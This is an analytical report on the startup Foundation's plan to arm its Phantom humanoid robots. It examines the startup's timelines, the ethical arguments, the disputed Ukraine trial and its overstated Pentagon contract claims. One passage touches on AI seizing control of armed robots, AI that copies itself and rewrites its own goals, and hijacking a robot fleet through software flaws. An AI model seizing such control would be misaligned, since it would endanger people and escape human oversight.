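Pathak first hinted at 2027 in the spring. "We want to be able to validate this year and scale next year," he said in Semafor's *Pentagon taps humanoid robot startups*. The Next Web's *A startup with Eric Trump as adviser is testing humanoid robots* summarised his May interview with CNBC, reporting that Foundation was aiming for front-line deployment with the US military within 12 to 18 months. Counted from May, that means between May and November 2027. Those robots would not necessarily be armed. The work Pathak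 cited as proof of the idea was picking up supplies, and carrying crates to a trench would also count as front-line deployment.

In a June interview with the BBC, republished by Hiru News, Pathak contrasted the US pilot, which stops short of firing weapons, with the testing in Ukraine, which he said included weaponisation. This is hard to reconcile with his statement a month later that weapons tests might begin the following year. He may have meant in June that the Ukrainian programme would eventually include weapons. Ukrainian officials and a journalist who travelled with the team dispute that the February trial happened, so the Ukrainian testing is a weak basis for dating the weapons work.

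By July, the earliest year for testing weapons on Phantoms had become 2027, the same year the robots were due to reach American front lines. Both dates can be right if the first robots at the front are unarmed. Otherwise, either the plan had slipped or the May version was too optimistic.

Foundation loosened its commitment to human control over the same months. In March it told Time that it intended to follow the rule that a person must approve any attack. By May, according to The Next Web, Pathak was saying that some armed uses would still require human confirmation, but that the robot would have to decide by itself in certain time-critical situations.

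Nothing suggests that Foundation linked the mortar video to 2027 when it released the footage. Duncan discusses the video alongside Pathak's hopes for autonomous weapons but gives no year, and Politis' account of the July interview doesn't mention a mortar. The date and the video seem to have become linked only in July, when the video and the interview were in the news within days of each other and both seemed to be about the same future. A caption or post from May could still show an earlier link.

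### The company's case for arming a humanoid

The simplest argument for the plan is that a robot can be destroyed in a soldier's place. LeBlanc sees "a moral imperative" to send robots to war instead of people. The most common example is being first into a building, where a defender may be waiting behind the door. A roboticist familiar with Foundation, who spoke to WIRED anonymously, cited Fallujah, where American troops went from house to house looking for insurgents. The roboticist thought a robot for that job was so close to feasible that it was surprising nobody had fielded one.

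Foundation's name alludes to Isaac Asimov, whose first law of robotics forbids a robot to harm a human or, through inaction, let one come to harm. According to Duncan, Pathak emphasizes the second half of the law, arguing that an armed robot obeys it by protecting people. But an armed robot would break the first half, so the law as Asimov wrote it gives his argument little support.

Sparing soldiers is still a good reason to build such a machine if it works, but the robot has to replace a person, and the mortar video is a poor example of that. Enemies with the right radar can trace a mortar round back to the tube and return fire, which endangers the whole crew. A robot that only loads replaces one crew member and leaves the gunner and the leader in danger. If an engineer has to stand by in case the robot falls over, just as many people are at risk as before.

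Pathak's second argument is about precision. He told Euronews that humanoids make sense where a mission has to succeed with little damage to buildings or harm to civilians. If the aim is mass destruction, he said, sending a group of them makes little sense because a bomb would be cheaper. He also told the BBC that autonomy can be more precise on the ground than in the air.

The strength of this argument depends on what the robot replaces. Suppose a sniper is on the third floor of an apartment block. If the commander won't risk soldiers on the stairs and would otherwise bomb the building, a robot that climbs up and shoots only the sniper would save everyone else inside. If the commander would otherwise send soldiers, the robot has to be more careful than they are. LeBlanc thinks it would be, because a machine feels no fear or fatigue and can show more restraint. For instance, it could wait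 to see whether a person is armed when a frightened soldier would shoot first. That is plausible, but it assumes that the robot can tell who is armed.

Foundation's best-known demonstration of weapons handling shows Phantom helping with the sort of attack that Pathak says humanoids should make less necessary. The mortar is an area weapon, so its crew aims at a place and the explosion hits whoever is near it. One of the US Army's 120 mm rounds has a lethal radius of 60 metres, which covers about 11,000 square metres. Guided rounds exist, but their accuracy depends on the round and on whoever located the target, not on the robot that drops the round into the tube.

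The footage better fits the argument that a humanoid can use what people already have. Pathak says there is no need to reinvent existing tools, from screwdrivers to weapons. LeBlanc listed .50-calibre guns, grenade launchers and humvees, and said a machine that can use all of them "unlocks the entire U.S. military". Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told CNBC that humanoids could also have an advantage over tracked or four-legged robots in cities, because people built the stairwells, ladders, basements and narrow corridors there for human movement.

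The video supports this premise, but only weakly. It shows a robot loading an ordinary mortar, which is designed for human hands, but a drop-fired mortar is one of the simplest weapons a soldier can operate. Unlike a mortar of this kind, a rifle has a trigger to squeeze, a safety catch to work and a magazine to change, and it must be held firmly against the recoil. According to WIRED, physical manipulation, including picking up a gun, remains a major unsolved problem for humanoids. Foundation seems to agree that the present hands are not enough. Pathak told the BBC that the next set of hands will have wrists that help the robot fire weapons.

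A more ambitious argument is that humanoid armies would deter war. Pathak imagines a ground force of hundreds of thousands of humanoids, so large that nobody would want to fight it. LeBlanc compares such armies to nuclear weapons because neither side gains an advantage by attacking once both have them. If a war did start, he expects it to become "an economic conflict" in which machines destroy machines.

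These two claims conflict. Nuclear weapons deter because the losses would be unbearable, but the appeal of a robot war is that a government would expect to lose only equipment, which gives it less reason to hold back. Robots could still deter an attacker by convincing it that it would fail, but only if they fight well and there are many of them. Foundation, with about ten robots deployed in the autumn of 2026, aims to build at least 40,000 a year by the end of 2027. At that rate, a force of 200,000 would take five years to build even if none broke. It would cost $20 billion at today's price, or $4 billion at Pathak's long-term goal of $20,000 per robot.

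The remaining argument is about competition with China. Pathak told Duncan that refusing to arm robots is pointless when China and Russia don't have the same qualms. Eric Trump was blunter in Fox Business' *Eric Trump-backed robot startup lands $24M Pentagon deal to compete with China*, saying "We have to win this race". This argument has some basis, because China has leading humanoid makers and publicly funded military robotics, although The Next Web notes that the extent of its trials is unclear. Dean Fankhauser of the robot marketplace Robozaps told the BBC that it is "fanciful" to think China could fight effectively with humanoids if a war over Taiwan started today, but he thought that might change in five or ten years.

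Even if China does build them, building the same thing may not be the best answer. Armies often answer a weapon with a cheaper one of another kind. Ukrainian drone units destroyed or disabled more than 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026, according to WinFuture's *Ukraine* (2026), and a humanoid walking across open ground would be an easy target for the same drones. Using a Chinese robot army as the main reason to be afraid also conflicts with Pathak's own view of the race. He told Time that a cold war is "genuinely a good thing" because it forces everyone to innovate, and that he wants China to have humanoid robots as well.

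### Whether robots would make war easier to start and harder to answer for

Nicole van Rooijen, who directs the international NGO coalition Stop Killer Robots, told the BBC that lethal autonomous weapons in any form lower the barrier to war, dehumanise it and blur accountability.

The worry that robots lower the barrier to war starts from the same fact as LeBlanc's moral imperative. If fewer soldiers die, a government suffers less political damage from a war and may fight more often. "The human cost of war sometimes keeps us out of war," said Jennifer Kavanagh of the think tank Defense Priorities. Suppose, as an invented example, that a country fights one war every ten years, and each war kills 1,000 of its soldiers and 10,000 civilians on the other side. If robots cut its soldiers' deaths to 100 per war but it fights twice as often, it loses 200 soldiers every ten years instead of 1,000,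 while civilian deaths double to 20,000. The robots would also have to halve the civilian deaths in each war to bring the total back to 10,000. So the argument about sparing soldiers depends on the argument about precision also being true.

Pathak told Euronews that he sees no reason to treat humanoids differently from the precision weapons that armies already use, such as armed drones and unmanned ground vehicles. This is a fair reply, because governments can already kill from a distance without risking a pilot, and one more remote weapon may not change their decisions much. But he is selling humanoids for work that drones can't do, such as searching houses or holding a street. That work still puts soldiers in danger, which makes governments hesitate. If Phantom works as well as he hopes, it will remove this restraint, which drones have left in place. Van Rooijen has less to fear on this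 count if the robot works badly.

The accountability debate is usually about who should answer for a robot that kills a civilian by mistake, the commander who sent it or the programmer who trained it. Bonnie Docherty, who teaches at Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, told Time that the legal, ethical and accountability concerns "outweigh any potential benefits". Michael Horowitz, a defence official in the Biden administration, disagrees. He told Duncan that the last point of human responsibility moves but "never goes away, at least according to Pentagon policy", because a commander will still have decided to use force.

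Horowitz is right that a policy can always name someone as responsible, but it is less clear that the person named would deserve the blame. If a commander sends a robot into a house after reasonable tests and it mistakes a broom for a rifle in a way no one could have predicted, the commander seems hardly to blame. The programmer, who never knew the house existed, is not an obvious culprit either. Teleoperation mostly removes this problem, because the operator sees the person and pulls the trigger. Docherty mainly worries about letting a machine make life-and-death decisions, so her objection applies fully to the time-critical cases in which Pathak wants the robot to decide alone, but only weakly to a Phantom under a soldier's control.

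Peter Asaro, a philosopher who chairs the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, objects that these machines will never understand the ethical meaning of what they do, which he calls "a question of human dignity." Better software wouldn't remove this objection. A defender of Phantom could answer that a dead civilian gains nothing from having a killer who understood, and that reducing deaths matters more.

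The danger to civilians is more of an engineering problem. Time gave the example of a child running towards a soldier with open scissors, which any adult would recognise as harmless. Robert Griffin, a roboticist in Florida who once advised a company that Foundation later bought, told the BBC that soldiers have fooled AI systems by somersaulting or putting cardboard boxes over their heads. Frightened civilians also behave strangely, though not on purpose, and a robot that has learned to recognise normal behaviour may see very little of it in a war.

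Van Rooijen finds the human form "extra worrying" for another reason. As people get used to humanoids in ordinary life, they may trust one they should run away from. This concern is more than theoretical because Foundation sells the same robot to factories and armies, and Eric Trump has said it will change hospitality too. Pathak's comparison with drones doesn't address her concern, because people don't expect drones to do everyday jobs such as carrying their luggage. Clear military markings might help a little.

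LeBlanc also counts it as an advantage that a humanoid gives off heat somewhat like a person's, because this may confuse enemy surveillance. But the resemblance could endanger people nearby. An enemy who can't tell robots from people on a thermal camera may start treating every warm shape as a robot, including civilians.

Finally, Time raised the possibility that an enemy could hijack a whole fleet of robots through a software flaw. Asked about AI seizing control of armed robots, Pathak said that an AI bent on destroying humanity would sooner use drones or nuclear weapons. He thought the nearer danger was people misusing freely available AI, for example to arm consumer drones. He said an AI that could rewrite its own goals and copy itself without large, detectable computing clusters was still "three, four, maybe five hops away". These remarks do not address ordinary hacking, which requires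 only a human enemy and a mistake in the code, and becomes more attractive as more robots run the same software.

### The robot makers that refuse

Foundation stands out partly because its competitors have promised not to arm their robots. In October 2022 Boston Dynamics and five other companies published an open letter promising not to weaponise their general-purpose robots or help others to do so. They were concerned about machines that can go almost anywhere and do many jobs, because they feared people would stop accepting such robots in homes and workplaces if the same models also carried guns. They did not object to the weapons that governments already use to defend themselves.

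Eight years before it signed the letter, the Canadian company Clearpath Robotics became the first in the industry to join an international campaign against autonomous weapons, a move led by its co-founder Ryan Gariepy. That commitment is narrower than the letter's in that it concerns who decides to attack, but broader in that it covers weapons of every shape. Gariepy objects on practical grounds. He asks people whether they would let a robot manage all their email, and says of the technology, "They fail in unexpected ways."

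Pathak thinks the refusal is a mistake. He told Assembly Magazine that pretending nobody needs to weaponise robots "sounds virtuous on face value, but it really isn't", and he told the BBC that it is dangerous for so few firms to follow Foundation. He reasons that the promises restrain only the companies that make them, so if the most careful companies refuse to arm their robots, American soldiers will get either worse armed robots or none.

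One of the six signatories, Unitree, is Chinese, which complicates but doesn't refute the claim that China doesn't share the scruples about arming robots. A company's promise doesn't bind the Chinese army, and in May 2024 Chinese state television showed a robot dog with a rifle on its back during an exercise with Cambodia. That is roughly what Pathak would predict and what the signatories feared. The letter has no penalty for breaking it, and a company can't do much about what a buyer attaches to a robot after the sale.

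Foundation didn't exist in 2022, so it hasn't broken the pledge other companies made that year. If it succeeds, keeping the pledge will cost those companies more, because they will be turning down orders that a competitor is willing to fill. If Phantom fails in the field or hurts someone, the pledge will look like a good business decision.

### Turrets and wheeled robots

Scott Patterson, the Marine veteran, made a practical objection rather than an ethical one, telling Focal News that an automatic turret would do the job. He is almost certainly right about the mortar. By the early 1970s the Soviet army had an automatic mortar, the Vasilek, which fired 82 mm rounds from clips of four, far faster than a person could drop them in.

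LeBlanc's reply would be that armies own huge stocks of weapons that have no such mechanism, and that a humanoid saves them from building a machine for each. His own examples make this less persuasive. The US military already mounts .50-calibre machine guns and grenade launchers on humvees in remote weapon stations, which a soldier inside the vehicle aims and fires with a screen and a joystick. One type of mount takes several kinds of gun. It can't reload itself from a crate, clear a jam, or climb down and carry the gun indoors. A humanoid that did those things reliably would add something, but much less than unlocking the entire military.

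Ukraine has tested the cheaper approach on a scale that no humanoid maker can match. Ground robots there, mostly low vehicles on wheels or tracks, carried out more than 7,000 operations in January 2026, according to eWeek's *Humanoid Military Robots Deployed to Ukraine for Battlefield Testing*. WinFuture, citing defence ministry figures, reports 31,398 supply and evacuation missions in October, or about 1,000 a day. The ministry has an interest in reporting large numbers, and its count may include failed missions, but even a tenth of the total would far exceed anything Phantom has done.

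Most of these missions are supply runs, which Foundation proposes as Phantom's first military job. Some of the machines also carry weapons. In late January, three Russian soldiers came out of a ruined building and surrendered to an armed Ukrainian ground robot. Time described the robot as a kind of small, unmanned tank, so taking prisoners evidently didn't require a human shape.

Legs wouldn't solve some of the problems that wheeled robots have, such as radio jamming. One Ukrainian operator said that when the enemy jams the radio, the camera picture freezes, and many vehicles then get stuck and are hit. The manufacturer Tencore has built an AI kit that lets its Termit vehicle find tracks and avoid obstacles. Tencore says a Termit with the kit completed a 17-hour route at the front in August, and it plans to deliver 210 more kits. Jamming would also cut off a teleoperated Phantom, which would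 then have to keep its balance without its operator.

The 4,000 Russian ground robots that Ukrainian drones knocked out would have cost $400 million if each had been a Phantom at today's price. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution argues in The Next Web that making robots look human is complex and expensive, while Ukraine has shown the need to adapt quickly and manufacture cheaply. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, expects tracked, flying and underwater robots to replace human forces before humanoids do.

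Bondar's argument is strongest inside buildings, which the Ukrainian figures barely cover. Supply vehicles can't climb ladders, and most can't open doors. But there are other alternatives to humanoids. Small drones already fly through windows, and Fankhauser told the BBC that four-legged robots cross difficult terrain faster and more efficiently than humanoids. He also said that today's commercial humanoids can barely pack boxes in a warehouse, "let alone open a door".

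A fair comparison would be to send all of these machines into the same unfamiliar building, with closed doors and rubble on the stairs, and record how many reached the top floor and what each lost robot cost. Phantom might do well at the doors if Foundation can make its hands work well. The stairs would be harder for the MK-1, since it can't get up after a fall.

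## The company's claims about Ukraine and Pentagon contracts

By May 2026, Foundation could tell reporters that, besides running factory pilots, it had tested Phantom in Ukraine and had $24 million in Pentagon contracts. These two claims probably drew more attention to its video of a robot with a mortar round. Both claims looked much weaker by November.

### The Ukraine trial as Foundation described it

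The Ukraine claim reached a wide audience in March 2026 through *March of the Machines* (Campbell, 2026), a Time article that The Independent reprinted. Campbell wrote that two Phantoms had gone to Ukraine in February, at first to support reconnaissance at the front. LeBlanc called what he found there "really shocking" because robots did most of the fighting and people supported them, the reverse of what he had known in Afghanistan. Campbell wrote that LeBlanc discovered this "upon taking Phantom to Ukraine", but LeBlanc's quoted words describe the war, not anything his robot did in it.

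The robots' job changed over the next three months. In April, the Business Insider article *This startup wants to build an army of humanoid robot soldiers* reported that they were going to Ukraine to demonstrate a supply transport scenario, while Semafor reported that tests there had begun. In May, Pathak told CNBC that testing had proved the MK-1 could pick up supplies in places where soldiers now risk their lives to do it. According to The Next Web, the US government backed these tests, Ukrainian officials took part, and Foundation called them the first known deployment of humanoid robots in a combat theatre. By June, the Ukrainian military was "currently" testing two units, according to the BBC report that Hiru News republished, and Pathak was saying that the work included weaponisation.

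These versions could both be true. Campbell's word "initially" allows for other jobs later, and an army that liked using a robot to carry things might then try it with a gun. But the claim kept growing without more supporting detail. Neither Campbell nor The Next Web names a Ukrainian unit, a place, or an official who watched the robots work. Secrecy could explain some of these omissions, since an army at war has good reasons not to reveal where it tests equipment.

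Reconnaissance was also an odd first use for this robot. The MK-1 isn't waterproof and can't get up after a fall, and Ukraine in February is snowy and muddy. A demonstration of the robot picking up a crate on firm, dry ground, with an engineer nearby, is much more plausible.

Many outlets repeated the claim, which made it look better supported than it was. Together, their reports are little better evidence than one statement from Foundation. UNITED24 Media's *Humanoid Robot Soldiers Have Arrived in Ukraine* attributed the delivery to what the company had told Time. Levytska (2026), in *Two humanoid soldier robots delivered to Ukraine by US company*, also cited Time, so two Ukrainian outlets were relying on an American magazine for an event in their own country. The claim then entered an incident monitor run by the OECD. The AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Deployment of AI-Powered Humanoid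 Soldier Robots in Ukraine* (2026) gives no source for the delivery and adds combat to the roles being tested. CNBC's version in May also came from the company. Kravchenko's summary of it for the Ukrainian site Babel, *CNBC*, attributes it to Pathak.

### The denials

Focal News reported in November that Craig Smith, a journalist who accompanied the team, said "they never crossed the border". Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence technology organisation, confirmed that no demonstrations took place. In an email, LeBlanc denied meaning to claim that the company had "actually delivered a demo".

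Smith was there, so his account is the most direct of the three. It's a little unclear whether "they" means the robots or the whole team. If it means only the robots, LeBlanc could have gone into Ukraine without them and seen the robot war he described to Time. If it means everyone, LeBlanc's description must come from another trip or from what people told him.

Brave1 would probably have known about a demonstration. It connects robot makers with the Ukrainian military, runs a scheme for foreign companies that want their equipment tested at the front, and compiles the national figures on ground-robot missions. It might still have missed a small one, because Ukrainian units have a lot of freedom to find their own equipment, and a brigade could have borrowed two robots without telling anyone in Kyiv.

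LeBlanc's email is in some ways the most damaging, because he had every reason to defend the claim. He was still at the company when Focal News published it. Pathak fired him on 25 November, according to *Robot-Soldier Startup Foundation Erupts in Founder Lawsuit* (Faisal, 2026), and LeBlanc then sued, so anything he says about Foundation from now on will need more caution. In the email, however, he withdraws only the claim about the demonstration and doesn't address whether the robots ever reached Ukraine.

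A witness, the likely host and a founder of the company agree that the February demonstration didn't happen, and all three are unlikely to be wrong. Foundation probably did set out to take two robots to Ukraine, since a journalist travelled with the team, but something stopped them before the border. In that case, the robots were "sent to Ukraine" but never arrived. Export papers are one possible obstacle, because the robot is marketed as a soldier.

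That reading could explain the February statement but not the later ones. By May, Pathak almost certainly knew whether the robots had arrived. He may have meant tests somewhere else, perhaps with Ukrainian officials watching, and CNBC or its readers may have assumed the tests took place in Ukraine. The June claim could be true if a second pair of robots entered the country after Smith's trip. Smith's account can't rule that out, and Brave1's denial does so only if it covers the whole year. A named unit or one photograph with a recognisable location would be enough to support the claim.

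Pathak does not seem to have answered Smith publicly. Ten days after the Focal News article, InternetUA still reported the trials as fact and credited them with improvements in the MK-2. It said the trials had shown that the robot needed stronger joints, a longer running time and the ability to get up after a fall, and it mentioned unnamed eyewitnesses.

These lessons are weak evidence of a trial, because Foundation could have learned most of them in San Francisco. Phantoms fell over in front of Campbell at the company's headquarters in late February. His article already lists waterproofing, larger batteries and a 175-pound (79 kg) load among the upgrades for an MK-2 then due in April, and a robot that lifts nearly four times as much needs stronger joints. Foundation can't have redesigned all this in response to a trial that was supposed to have started only in February.

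Foundation presented its weapons tests as a continuation of the pilots in Ukraine, so the dispute matters for the arming plan. Without those pilots, the tests would have to build on Phantom's work in factories and in the US military's own programme.

### How the $24 million grew into a single contract

In 2025 NewsNation described Foundation as "actively seeking" contracts with the Department of Defense. De Boer's *SF Startup Pitches Trump on Militarizing Humanoid Robots* later put the company's defence contracts at $10 million. On 26 February 2026 eWeek reported at least $18 million from the Army, Air Force and Navy, a figure the television station NBC Bay Area had taken from federal contracting data. In March Campbell put the total at $24 million.

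Campbell described the $24 million as the combined worth of several research contracts with the three services. By 3 April Semafor had called it a "$24 million deal" that Foundation had recently signed. Later that month the presenter Maria Bartiromo said on Fox Business that the company had "just secured a $24 million contract with the Pentagon", and the Fox Business article about the interview also describes a single Pentagon contract. Unless Foundation won a second $24 million within weeks of the first, "just secured" was wrong, because Time had reported the total in March.

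Foundation's $24 million from the Pentagon is spread across several research contracts rather than one big contract. According to The Next Web, they cover feasibility testing in inspection, logistics and weapons handling, so the military is paying to find out whether the robots are useful. The distinction matters because a viewer who hears that the Pentagon has awarded a robot company $24 million will naturally think it is buying robots. At roughly $100,000 each, that sum would pay for 240 Phantoms.

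Campbell added that one of the contracts was an "SBIR Phase 3", which effectively made Foundation an approved military vendor. Under the US Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR) programme, federal agencies pay small companies to develop new technology. A company first gets a small Phase I award to show that an idea is feasible, then a larger Phase II award to develop it. Phase III covers work that follows from the earlier phases, with money from outside the programme. An agency can give the company a Phase III contract without opening it to competitors, but it doesn't have to buy anything. If the company is sold, this advantage can pass to the new owner.

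### What the federal records contain

Focal News reported that federal spending records contain no $24 million contract awarded to Foundation. Its subsidiary Boardwalk Robotics has four contracts worth $3.22 million in total. A year before the Fox interview, Boardwalk's research partner IHMC won a much larger award, apparently about $24 million.

The Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC) is a non-profit research institute in Pensacola with a long record in walking robots. It developed a humanoid called Nadia with Boardwalk. According to *Eric Trump's Robot Soldier Startup Fails to Pay Employees* (Wilkins, 2026), Foundation bought Boardwalk in 2024, and the $24 million contract reportedly came from that purchase. IHMC is a separate organisation that was not part of the sale, and its awards belong to it.

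The simplest explanation for the $24 million figure is that Foundation, or someone who summarised its business, counted IHMC's award as the company's own. The amounts match, and the purchase of Boardwalk could have led someone to think the money came with it. Boardwalk may receive part of the award through a subcontract, since research institutes often pay partners to build hardware, but its share would be less than $24 million. The federal database lists subcontracts separately from the main award.

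Campbell wrote of several contracts with the Army, Navy and Air Force, but IHMC's award is a single contract. Someone may have added its value to that of Boardwalk's four contracts and rounded the total, or the two amounts may match by coincidence.

The company might instead have counted the potential value of its contracts. A government contract often has a first part that the agency has committed to pay for and optional later parts that it may never order. The federal database lists both the committed amount and the potential total, and companies prefer to use the total. To explain the whole gap, the potential value of Boardwalk's four contracts would have to be about seven and a half times the $3.22 million in the records. That is possible, particularly with a Phase III contract, but it is a large multiple for research awards that average about $800,000.

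Some of the money could also be in the database under another name. For example, when the Pentagon works through a consortium of companies, the records may list the firm that manages the consortium rather than the member that does the work. Delay is a weaker explanation, because Pentagon contracts generally appear in the public data about three months late, so one signed by April should have been visible well before November.

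NBC Bay Area's figure is the best reason not to dismiss the $24 million altogether. Its journalists looked at federal data in February and found at least $18 million, nearly six times what Focal News reported nine months later. Contracts sometimes shrink, but hardly by that much, so the two outlets presumably counted different things. NBC may have included potential values or some of IHMC's money. A list of contract numbers would show which, since anyone could look them up in a few minutes. A company with $24 million in unclassified contracts would normally be glad to provide one.

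Until Foundation does so, $3.22 million is the safer figure for what the Pentagon has awarded to a company that Foundation owns. Focal News' *Foundation Cofounder Sues SoMa Robotics Startup, Alleging Fraud and Unpaid Wages* (2026) notes that the founders have also spoken of "numerous government contracts". It is unclear whether four contracts count as numerous. Campbell reported that Phantom was due to begin tests with a Marine Corps course on entering buildings, where it would learn to place explosives on doors. A Pentagon spokesman told him that the department was still exploring humanoid prototypes that could work alongside soldiers. The military's interest seems real, though the spokesman's statement doesn't confirm the amount.

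Foundation's earlier fundraising claims make it harder to attribute the $24 million figure to careless addition. In June 2024 CNBC reported that the company had been raising money with claims that General Motors had promised to invest and had placed a $300 million order. General Motors denied all of it. According to The Next Web's *A startup with a bankrupt fintech CEO and a president's son*, LeBlanc confirmed the denial and said he was "embarrassed" that the marketing materials existed. In that case and in the Ukraine one, Foundation seems to have presented a hope as fact. The contract claims are a milder case, since Boardwalk's four contracts do appear in the records.

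### Eric Trump's role and the charge of corruption

Campbell's article also revealed that Eric Trump, an investor in Foundation, had recently become its chief strategic adviser. He said on Fox Business that he had seen the robots in action and had invested because of the pressure to get ahead of China. He appeared beside Pathak in the interview where the $24 million was announced, so viewers saw the president's son promoting a company that had supposedly won a Pentagon contract.

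Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, called the contracts "corruption in plain sight". In response, a company spokesperson told CNBC that Eric Trump had invested before taking his advisory post, and that he and Foundation both wanted to bring manufacturing back to the United States.

The spokesperson's reply does little to answer Warren's complaint, which is about the contracts. An earlier investment only means that Eric Trump had a financial interest in them for longer. The reply would address a suspicion that Foundation had given him shares in return for his advice. The important dates are when he invested and when the Pentagon made each award, and the spokesperson gives neither in The Next Web's account.

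The evidence that weakens Foundation's claim also weakens Warren's allegation of corruption. If most of the $24 million is IHMC's, the Pentagon gave it to a non-profit institute with its own reputation in robotics, about a year before the Fox interview. Any contracts that Boardwalk held when Foundation bought it in 2024 date from before Donald Trump returned to office, so his son can't have influenced them. And if only $3.22 million went to the company, the alleged corruption would involve much less money. Foundation could have used this defence, but only by admitting that the $24 million was not a new contract of its own.

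The conflict of interest remains. Eric Trump gains if Foundation's value rises, and large military orders would raise it far more than research awards have. The officials who decide on those orders work for his father and know that he advises the company, which could influence their decisions even if nobody asks them to favor it. The law does little to prevent this. The main criminal statute on conflicts of interest exempts the president and doesn't treat an adult child's investments as the parent's own.

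The possible Phase III contract makes this worry more serious. An agency can award such work without competition, so there would be no losing bidder to complain, and outsiders would have trouble telling a sensible choice from a favour. Publishing the award dates, the agency's reasons for choosing Foundation and any contacts between Eric Trump and procurement officials would help them judge. The public evidence so far establishes a conflict of interest, but not that he obtained a contract for the company.

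## How the press reported the video and the plan in July 2026

Between 16 and 25 July 2026, news outlets in at least six countries wrote about Foundation's plan to arm its robots. Most of the coverage goes back to three interviews Pathak gave to Euronews, WIRED and the Washington Post. Of the resulting articles, only Duncan's in the Post seems to mention the mortar video, and only Euronews' seems to mention the year 2027.

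### How 2027 got into the headlines

Euronews published Pascale Davies's interview with Pathak on the morning of 16 July. The original reporting came from Pathak, who told Davies that he expected to begin testing weapons options "as early as next year". He was also the source for almost everything else about the robot, from the tests in Ukraine to the specifications of the MK-2. Davies added some legal background. In Politis's retelling, no treaty deals specifically with humanoid or autonomous robots in combat, so they fall under existing humanitarian law, which requires weapons to distinguish combatants from civilians.

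The closest thing to a critic in the interview is António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, who had attacked "killer robots" in a LinkedIn post the week before. Davies asked Pathak about the ban Guterres wants. But Guterres was writing about lethal autonomous weapons in general, and his objection would apply even to a robot that worked perfectly. Neither Politis nor Népszava's *Terminátor helyett Phantom* (2026), a Hungarian newspaper's account of the same interview, mentions an engineer or a soldier who doubted the robot itself.

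Pathak was talking about tests, but Euronews' headlines are about war. In the headline on its English article, Euronews asks when humanoids could go to war and answers "Sooner than you think". In the version for sharing on social media, it asks when they *will* go to war and answers "As early as 2027, CEO says". Its editions in other languages followed within six minutes and were just as firm. In French, *Des robots humanoïdes au front dès 2027, selon leur PDG* (2026) puts robots at the front from 2027. In Spanish, *Robots humanoides en guerra, el CEO prevé que sea en 2027* (2026) reports that the chief executive expects humanoids to be at war that year.

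Euronews reported the test as a deployment before Politis did. Politis' headline says combat robots "could deploy" as soon as 2027, which is more cautious than the French headline, and the line beneath Politis' headline refers to testing.

Euronews may have had some reason for its wording, since Foundation was already aiming in May to deploy robots on the front line during 2027. But those robots might only have carried supplies, and few people who read that robots are going to war will imagine them doing just that.

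In the English headline, the firm testing the robots in Ukraine predicts that they will go to war sooner than people think. The longer headline over the Hungarian edition, Euronews' *Humanoid robotok háborúban* (2026), translates as "according to Ukrainian tests, closer than you would think", which makes a company's forecast look like a finding.

### WIRED's request for the contracts

Will Knight's WIRED report came out on 17 July, according to the news summary in Simplify's job listing. Like Davies, Knight interviewed Pathak, but he also spoke to people who build humanoids, including Robert Griffin of IHMC, a former adviser to Boardwalk. Griffin said it was "difficult to disentangle the current state of the art from the potential". The mortar video presents the same difficulty, although Knight mentions neither the video nor 2027.

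Rodney Brooks was more pessimistic. He expects humanoids to need more than a decade to work reliably in complex, unfamiliar places. Knight puts that period before the ten years Brooks estimates it takes to get from a lab demonstration to a first deployment. If the two periods are consecutive, a robot that can clear an unfamiliar building is more than twenty years away, but Brooks may have meant them to overlap.

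These objections are technical. Knight raised ethical objections without quoting a campaigner. Pathak replied that doomsday scenarios are "very, very overblown for humanoids".

Most usefully, Knight asked Foundation for details of its government contracts. The company described two that it had inherited from Boardwalk and three that had come through IHMC. WIRED concluded that Foundation didn't appear to have won any new government money by itself. The check was limited, because it relied on the company's own list and Knight published no amounts. But Foundation had good reason to mention its best contracts, so it would presumably have listed a $24 million award if it had won one itself.

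Knight's findings also make it more likely that the $24 million includes IHMC's money. They don't quite match the federal records, where Focal News later found four Boardwalk contracts. Foundation may have left out contracts that had ended.

ИноСМИ's *Стартап Трампа собрался вооружить роботов. Эксперты дают разные оценки* (2026), a Russian version that appeared the next day, kept Knight's paragraph on the contracts. Its headline, however, refers to "Trump's start-up" without a first name, so most readers will think of the president. The translator also strengthened a sentence about autonomy. Knight wrote that Foundation often portrays its robots performing tasks autonomously, which could describe a robot that only stacks boxes by itself. In the Russian version, the company presents them as fully autonomous systems.

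Also on 18 July, the games site Kotaku published *Eric Trump Is Building An Army Of Humanoid Robot Soldiers* (Kotzer, 2026). The title presents Trump, an investor and adviser, as the builder, though Kotzer doubted that he could "actually pull this off".

### The Post's argument about autonomous weapons

Duncan's article appeared on 20 July, and only a small part of it is about Foundation. It opens with Pathak looking for his next business and with the mortar video. Duncan then places him in "an increasingly vocal group" of founders, investors and national security experts who see autonomous weapons as a vital new frontier. They believe such weapons could make attacks more precise and deter America's enemies. Duncan thinks the argument has become urgent because AI is improving quickly and the Trump administration wants the Pentagon to use it.

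The US military has boasted that AI tools greatly increased the pace of its strikes in Iran. In June Trump signed a memorandum directing officials to take account of AI's rapidly growing capabilities, and he blamed past presidents for making it too hard for troops to get new technology. The Pentagon is rewriting a Biden-era policy on autonomous weapons. At the United Nations, American officials have argued against any standard that "stigmatizes innovation".

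Congress has partly sided with the administration. A Senate defence bill would direct the Pentagon to "maximize" its use of AI and autonomous systems, while leaving human commanders responsible for the use of force. Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democratic senator from New York, proposed stricter limits, but the Armed Services Committee rejected the strictest of them.

Duncan also points out that the military already relies on highly automated weapons, such as the Close-In Weapon System, a ship-mounted gun that shoots down incoming missiles. The next step would be drones and robots that choose their own targets. That would be a big change, because a missile heading for a warship is almost certainly hostile, while a person standing in a kitchen may be a soldier or someone who lives there.

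Duncan offers less evidence about Silicon Valley. Pathak is the only founder Duncan names who wants to build such weapons, and Horowitz, who answers some of the objections to them, is a former defence official. Much of Duncan's reporting on the AI industry describes resistance. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, sought guarantees that the Pentagon would not use it in fully autonomous weapons, and Trump officials called the company a national security risk. OpenAI kept working with the military but said it had secured protections against that use. One of its top robotics experts resigned anyway, and protesters left body bags outside its San Francisco office.

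The Pentagon seems to have turned towards autonomous weapons much more clearly than the technology industry has. The founders who agree with Pathak may well be becoming more outspoken, as Duncan writes, but Pathak was still an exception among the makers of general-purpose robots.

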